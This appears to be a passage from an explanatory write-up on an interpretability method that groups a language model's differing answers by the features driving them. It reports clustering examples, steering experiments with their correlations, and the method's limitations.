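In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked who sang a song about God being "one of us", and it invented many different artists. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the method found three clusters, which differed in style: a solo artist with the song title in bold, a band with a description, and a solo artist with plain formatting. Raising $\beta$ to 0.75 split the band cluster into responses that listed members and responses that gave a musical genre. The artists named varied widely within each of the three original clusters. These groups would be useful to an analyst studying how the model writes, but they follow the wrong distinction for one trying to identify its belief about who sang the song.

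### Steering with a cluster's features

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the features behind a cluster influence its answers. For the most central answer in each cluster, they picked the five or ten features with the largest attributions and weakened or strengthened them while the model processed the prompt. They measured how much this changed the model's scores for other answers in the cluster.

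The rank correlation between the strength of the change and its effect ranged from 0.20 to 0.35. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 with a randomly chosen answer from the same cluster instead of the central one, and from −0.13 to 0.05 with clusters based only on meaning. In one cluster, whose answers described a television programme as funded by its production company, strengthening the central answer's features raised the scores of all the other answers tested. Strengthening a randomly chosen answer's features raised the scores of 70% of them, and by much less on average.

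Correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 suggest that the patterns give only loose control over the direction of responses, although a plain-language summary of *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* describes them as a way to control it. The result also follows partly from the method. An attribution estimates how an answer's scores change when a feature changes, so answers with similar attributions should respond similarly if the estimates are accurate. The measure compares an answer's tokens with the rest of the vocabulary, not with the answers in other clusters, so it doesn't show that steering favours one cluster over another.

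This method needs no labels or contrast pairs, but it needs transcoders trained for the model. The analyst also has to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and find a prompt to which the model gives different answers for different reasons. The method only measures the influence of the prompt, which fades as an answer gets longer. In a test on the smaller Qwen3-4B, the model's own earlier words had more influence than the prompt after about 30 tokens, so the method would be poorly suited to a long chain of thought.

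Studying a single prompt also can't establish that the same goal influences both a recipe and a poem. Attributions from different prompts can't be compared directly, because they record where in the prompt each feature occurs. Adding up each feature's influence over all positions would allow this comparison, with the usual risk that the clusters reflect subject matter rather than goals.
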